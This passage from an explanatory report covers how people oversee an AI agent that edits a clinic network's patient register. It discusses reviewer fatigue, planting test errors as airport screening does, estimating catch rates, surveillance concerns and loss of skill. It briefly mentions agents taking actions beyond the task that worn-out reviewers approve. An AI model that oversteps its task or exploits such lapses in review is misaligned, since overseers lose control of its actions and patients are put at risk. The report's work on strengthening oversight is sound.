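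Some people expect these effects to fade as users adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent acts and needs authorisation, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Claude Code figures give the objection some support, because experienced users interrupt more often. But those users may not be catching more errors, and nobody has published how many they missed.

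Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users seldom read them closely, and that no screen prevents exhaustion after hours of approvals. The Microsoft Research studies support them, since a clearer display did not raise the share of errors caught. Anthropic's automated checker is better evidence for the objection, because it kept blocking dangerous commands when people had stopped doing so. Mitchell and colleagues accept such checks as a supplement to human review.

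The third objection is that well-aligned models, which reliably do what people want, will need little review. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such models, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers would not produce them. The objection has some force for a patient register. If an agent's phone number updates became nearly perfect, reviewing each one would waste reviewers' time. The few remaining errors would also be the hardest to catch, so careful review of a small sample would serve the clinics better than a cursory review of every update.

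### Remedies

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), one reviewer gets five requests and reads them all, while another gets hundreds and is just clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth. A system that refers fewer actions to a person can therefore be safer, provided it refers the right ones.

Asking reviewers for approval less often is not enough, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some people wrote rules in advance that allowed certain actions or required the agent to ask. They saw fewer requests about actions that went beyond the task than people who decided case by case, but they also stopped fewer of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 themselves. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the dangerous ones.

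So which merges the overseer reviews matters more than how many. Suppose two of the clinics' 60 daily merges are wrong. If the software picks out the 15 with conflicting details and both errors are among them, the share of reviewed merges that are wrong rises from one in 30 to about one in eight. Each request should show the conflict, such as the two insurance numbers. The overseer also needs a random sample of the other 45, because the software may have missed an error. Routine phone number changes can go into one batch, since people seem to examine a whole plan more critically than a stream of single steps.

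Breaks and rotation are commonly advised, but there is little direct evidence for them. American airport screeners work on X-ray images for at most 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), who proposed ways to test that limit, could not establish where it came from. Breaks should help with wandering attention, but they probably won't help reviewers catch rare errors. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) found that dividing up a search did not restore detection of rare targets.

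Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. For the clinics, an overseer could review merges for an hour and then register new patients by hand, which also maintains that skill. A network with one overseer can't rotate, and people often need time to pick up where they left off after switching.

Limiting how many changes an overseer reviews is the most direct way to reduce time pressure. An overseer who reviews for four hours a day can check the day's 60 merges and about 120 simple changes, but not all 1,000. The clinics need to decide beforehand what happens to the rest. Merges above the limit should wait until the next day, while phone number changes can go through and overseers can check a sample later. The limit makes things worse if the software approves whatever the overseer hasn't reached by five o'clock.

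Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers decide before seeing the agent's proposal, to keep them from anchoring, or holding too closely to the first answer they see. In the pathology experiment, the experts had made their own estimates first, but in their final answers they still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for their own. However, they had made those estimates at least two weeks earlier, and the experiment did not compare them with experts who had made none. People may stick more firmly to an answer they wrote down a few seconds before seeing the AI's.

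Merges are especially hard to review because the request itself shows that the agent thinks both files belong to one person. The software could mix pairs of files the agent proposes merging with pairs it has decided not to merge, and have the overseer decide whether each pair belongs to one person, so that the overseer can't simply agree with the agent. This takes longer, so it suits merges and allergy changes better than phone number changes.

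Rewards can make misses matter more to reviewers, but their effect is limited. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but less than how often the targets appeared did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports gains from people's own interest in the task and from misleading feedback about their answers. Employers can encourage that interest but shouldn't mislead their staff. Small bonuses may do little, as in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

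Removing bad incentives is probably more useful than adding good ones. An overseer with a target of 120 changes an hour can meet it most easily by approving everything. The clinics could instead score overseers on cases with known answers. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an agent's work should not gain from the approval. In a clinic network, the overseer should therefore not report to the manager who promised that the agent would clear the backlog of duplicate files by spring.

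## Testing overseers at work and keeping up their skills

An overseer's review can get worse without any sign in the register. To measure an overseer's catch rate, the clinics need to know how many errors there were to find, and the simplest way is to plant some themselves.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports test screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags during normal shifts and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million of these pictures.

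The software aimed to put a fake item in 2.9% of bags. When screeners suspected a threat, they pressed a button, and the system immediately showed them whether the item was fake. If it was, they examined the same bag again without the fake item. If it wasn't, staff inspected the bag.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose catch rate on fake items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one. Scores on fake items therefore help predict how well screeners find real ones, but they overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes. Similarly, an overseer who catches 85% of planted errors may well catch a smaller share of the agent's own errors.

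Scores on fake items rose over the four years to around 90%. Experience, training and better selection of staff could explain the rise, but so could familiarity with the fake items. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures each, with every item shown from four angles, and the average screener saw 345 fakes every half-year. At that rate, a screener would see the same item several times. Everyone at the airport worked with fake items, so there was no comparison group to test whether the method made people better at finding real ones.

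Fakes can also be easy to recognise. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners rated about a third of the pictures unrealistic. Another risk is that a screener who hears that an item is not one of the fakes will conclude that the bag is harmless.

Someone also has to review the test results. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, wrote in *Threat Image Projection* that the tests let it evaluate individuals and shape its training. In 2016 the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that some airports had not reported test data over six years and that officials did not systematically analyse results for national trends. GAO traced the missing projection results to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

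### Planting errors without damaging the register

A planted error should exist only in the review queue, the list of changes waiting for an overseer's decision, just as the fake gun appears only on the screener's screen.

Suppose the software adds a proposal to the morning's queue to merge two invented patients, Maria Lund and Maria Lundh. It shows their files and registration forms from the practice copy in the usual layout. Their record numbers do not exist in the live register, and the register's server rejects any change that contains one. If the overseer approves the merge and the queue software fails to stop it, the live register still does not change. An administrator can check the change log each night to confirm that none of the invented numbers appear in it.

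The software should reveal that a case was planted as soon as the overseer decides on it, or earlier if they are about to phone a clinic about it. It should also leave planted cases out of the agent's error rate and out of any data the supplier uses for training.

For simple changes, the software could alter a real proposal, for instance by showing the daughter's phone number where the agent had correctly proposed the father's. The overseer would then have to review the real proposal, just as screeners must still check the bag. If the block failed, the false number could end up in a real patient's file, so invented patients are safer for tests involving merges and allergies.

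Reviews done after a change are harder to test this way, because the entry should already be in the register, but an overseer who opens the file from another screen will not find it. Short sessions on the practice copy avoid the problem, but overseers then know they are being tested. To test for missing entries, the trainer can add an invented form that reports a new allergy and an invented file that lacks it. The server must also refuse the overseer's correction.

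When an overseer objects to a real merge, the screen should send the merge for a second look without showing that it is not a test. An overseer who knew it was real might drop a justified objection, as the screener might with the bag.

### What a score can tell the clinics

Suppose an overseer, Karim, catches 17 of 20 planted errors, or 85%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range from a small sample, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%.

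The catch rate gives an estimate of the errors that stay in the register if Karim reviews every change:

errors left = changes × prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

Prevalence is the share of all reviewed changes that are wrong. For the clinics, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.15, or 1.5 uncorrected errors a day. The ends of the interval give about 0.5 and 3.6 a day, so Karim might leave between 10 and 72 errors uncorrected in a month of 20 working days.

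The estimate is far too low if Karim reviews for four hours a day, which is enough time for all 60 merges but only about 120 of the other 940 changes. If two of the ten wrong changes are merges, he will see both and, on average, one of the other eight. He will catch about 2.6 of these three, leaving about 7.4 wrong changes in the register. More practice would hardly reduce that number, but choosing better which changes to review could.

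The table shows how well different numbers of planted errors distinguish a good overseer, who catches 85% of them in the long run, from a weak one, who catches 65%.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that the good overseer fails | Chance that the weak overseer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18% | 26% |
| 20 | 16 | 17% | 12% |
| 50 | 38 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 76 | 1% | 1% |

Twenty test errors are too few for a decision about one overseer, while 50 are reasonable and 100 are good. Telling an overseer who catches 85% of errors from one who catches 75%, with a 5% risk of misjudging either, would take about 170 test errors.

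If the clinics added five planted errors to Karim's 180 daily reviews, a rate close to the airport's 2.9%, he would review 100 of them in a month. The extra reviews would take him less than ten minutes a day. They would also raise the share of errors in what he reviews from about 1.7% to about 4.3%, which should partly counter the tendency to miss rare errors.

Buser and colleagues approached the question through reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. They found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

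new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a test with 100 planted errors has a reliability, *r*, of 0.7, a test with 200 would have a reliability of about 0.82. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a result has consequences for the person. At the airport, reaching 0.8 took 159 fake items per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most scores were close to the maximum. At five planted errors a day, Karim would need between six and 13 weeks to review that many. The clinics can shorten this time by removing the planted errors that everybody catches.

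Even 100 planted errors include only about 12 of each of the eight kinds, so one person's score on one kind, such as outdated rules, will be mostly luck. The combined score of all the overseers on that kind could still show that the course taught it badly.

Planted errors don't measure how often overseers raise false alarms. The airport's data didn't show this either, because its system did not record false alarms separately. To measure them, the clinics could mix in old changes that two people have already confirmed as correct, including some that look suspicious.

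### Other ways to check the checkers

Managers could also look at figures that need no planting. Each can mislead them in a different way.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | A decline in noticing known kinds of error | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Second review of a random sample | Real errors that the overseer approved | Errors that both reviewers overlook |
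| Time per item | Approval too fast for anyone to have opened the files | An overseer who looks at the files without taking them in |
| Rate of disagreement with the agent | A sudden drift towards approving everything | Whether the objections are justified |

In a second review, a colleague rechecks changes that the overseer approved, ideally without knowing the verdict. Of the four methods, only this one uses the agent's real mistakes in their real proportions, but it is slow. If Karim leaves 1.5 errors among some 950 approved changes, his colleague has to recheck more than 600 to find one, which takes over five hours. Even if the colleague finds no errors in 300 approved changes, up to about 1% of all approved changes could still be wrong, the same as the error rate before any review.

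If two reviewers check the same changes independently, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose Karim finds eight errors, his colleague finds nine, and six are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 9 / 6, or 12. Together they found 11, so about one error remains. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same difficult cases, which is likely if both trust the agent's explanations.

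The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. If Karim's average review time for a merge drops from three minutes to 40 seconds, he has almost certainly stopped opening the forms. An average that stays at three minutes does not show that he is checking carefully, because he may be answering emails while the review is open.

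The paper also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A falling rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the overseer has given up, but in the register the numbers help distinguish the two. Suppose Karim catches 85% of wrong changes and objects to 4% of correct ones. He then objects to about 48 of 1,000 changes, 40 of which are correct. Even if the agent became perfect, he would still object to 40. If he objects to only 20, fewer errors by the agent can't fully explain the drop. He is probably demanding more evidence before he objects, unless the agent's correct changes have also come to look less odd.

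### Surveillance and targets

Mitchell and colleagues concede in the same paper that recording how long clerks look at each file and slipping fake cases into their work are forms of workplace surveillance. They warn that employers could use data collected for oversight to judge staff instead, and they leave open how best to weigh that risk.

The clinics can limit the harm by telling overseers that planted errors exist, what the software records, who sees those records and when the clinics delete them. Screeners at the European airport knew about the fake items. The trainer could see individual results, while managers saw only the group's. When every overseer misses the same planted merge, the screen or the checklist is probably at fault. But the clinics shouldn't promise that results will never have consequences. Someone who keeps missing wrong merges after more practice puts patients at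 risk and should do other work.

The other objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake items. Overseers with a bonus at stake might swap tips on how to spot invented patients, or look for the kinds of error that trainers plant and neglect the rest.

Medicine has a similar dispute. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the rate works because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor looks. Software that points out tiny adenomas could raise the rate without preventing more cancers, and also makes the rate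 easier to game.

A rising score on planted errors in the register is a good sign only if second reviews also find fewer real errors. If they don't, overseers have probably learned to recognise the planted errors, and the trainer should replace them, preferably with the agent's recent mistakes under changed names. Keeping the scores separate from pay removes most of the reason to cheat. The clinics could still offer practice to overseers with low scores, who have less reason to avoid practice than a loss of pay.

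### Does working with AI wear away skill?

Planted errors test whether overseers still notice mistakes in the agent's proposals, but not whether they could still match files or register patients on their own, which they will need to do when the agent is out of service.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then performed colonoscopies with or without the software depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

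Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The comparison over time was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. A different mix of patients or more hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

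Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect the rate. Zhou also doubts that the result applies to doctors in the United States, where the target rate is 35%.

In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% found before it was introduced. If they had only come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well as before when using it. Either the patients or the workload changed, or the doctors looked less carefully in general. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline.

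A longer study found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years, with detection software in half of its examination rooms. In examinations without the software, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others did not change significantly. This study was also observational. Henry and East point out that doctors found invasive cancers significantly more often without the software, and suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers were large and few (31 without the software and 16 with it), and that unmeasured differences between patients are the more likely cause. They also consider studies of skill loss too varied to support definite conclusions.

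If the Polish result is real, the doctors more likely began searching less actively than forgot what an adenoma looks like, since they had decades of experience and only three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of motivation and focus. Overseers could decline in the same way if software flags the 15 riskiest merges each day, because they may skim the rest. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

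Forgetting a skill completely seems to take longer. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. After losing it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how people lose skills they don't practice. After more than a year without practice, people scored about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. That would put the average person below about nine in ten of those who had just finished training. Only three results covered gaps that long, and the loss did not grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 standard deviations after one to seven days and 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the studies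 tested different tasks.

In their comparisons, people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and more accuracy than speed (1.00 against 0.32). Both findings are unfavorable for overseers, because comparing two patient files is a mental task that depends on accuracy. People also kept far more skill when the later test resembled the training, but only four results came from tests that differed from it.

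Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, used 457 reports to estimate how quickly skills decline without use. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. The review covers skills with a physical component, so these figures apply only loosely to repairing records. Given the difference that Arthur and colleagues found, a purely mental skill may fade faster.

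Overseers use some skills much more often than others. Karim compares files every day, so that skill should hold up. The skills most likely to fade are repairing a Berg-type merge, which he may do twice a year, and registering a patient by hand, which he may never do once the agent does all the routine registrations.

### Learning with an AI system at hand

People new to a job have less skill to lose, but relying on AI may stop them from acquiring it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the larger of two such experiments, which analysed 585 people, those given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for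 answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways. The session took about 15 minutes.

Scientific American reports on a trial at Anthropic that is closer to an overseer's work. Fifty-two software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

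By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In a school trial with about 1,000 students, an AI tutor that gave answers lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations.

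*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which later performance was more closely linked to how much people had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss, and proposes testing people after the assistance is removed.

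These experiments mostly involved people learning something new, so the results apply more to a newly hired overseer than to a clerk who has worked on the register for ten years. They strengthen the case for choosing overseers who have already maintained records by hand.

### A refresher schedule

A schedule for the clinics could look like this. The last column separates what research supports from what is a guess.

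| What overseers do | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Review about five planted errors | Every working day | Airport data support the method, and calculation supports the number |
| Match files and register patients without the agent | Two hours a week | Evidence that unused skills fade, but the amount is judgement |
| Repair a bad merge in the practice copy | Every three months | Skill-decay research gives a rough limit, but the interval is judgement |
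| Practise on new cases | Before a new agent version or a new rule goes live | Laboratory evidence that practice helps mainly with the failures people have met |
| Retake the full test | After three months away | Skill-decay research, with a cautious choice of interval |
| Do extra practice on the errors they missed | When they catch fewer than 76 of 100 planted errors | Calculation, based on a judgement that 85% is good and 65% is weak |

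In the weekly session, overseers should decide whether pairs of files belong to one person before they see the agent's proposals. The trainer can include ten pairs with known answers and track the scores from month to month. A drop in scores would show a loss of skill that good proposals from the agent might otherwise hide.

People in Tatel and Ackerman's review lost half of their gain in accuracy in about six months. Since repairing a record is mental work, a three-month interval for repairs leaves some margin, though nobody has measured how quickly this skill fades.

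A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, so the trainer has few examples of them to plant at first. For the first two weeks, overseers could check a larger random sample and pass every error to the trainer to turn into a practice case. When a rule changes, as the one on closing referrals did in May, the trainer can write the cases before it takes effect. These should include a few record changes that were correct under the old rule when they were made, or overseers may start to undo such changes.

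The clinics should apply the 76-in-100 limit once a month. If Karim still catches 85% of planted errors, he has about a 7% chance of failing at least once a year when tested on 100 errors a month. Testing him on 50 errors every two weeks, with a pass mark of 38, would raise that chance to more than even. One failure can lead straight to extra practice on the kinds of error he missed, because an unnecessary hour of practice does him little harm. After two failures in a row, he should go back to reviewing beside a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a break or a change of task after missed planted errors, and either would make more sense than a course if he misses them mainly in the last hour of the day.

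The planted errors, the weekly session and the quarterly drill together take each overseer roughly three hours a week. If the clinics can't spare that much time, they could first shorten the weekly session from two hours to one, since no study shows that the longer session works better. They should keep the quarterly repair drill, because overseers may get no other practice at making repairs.
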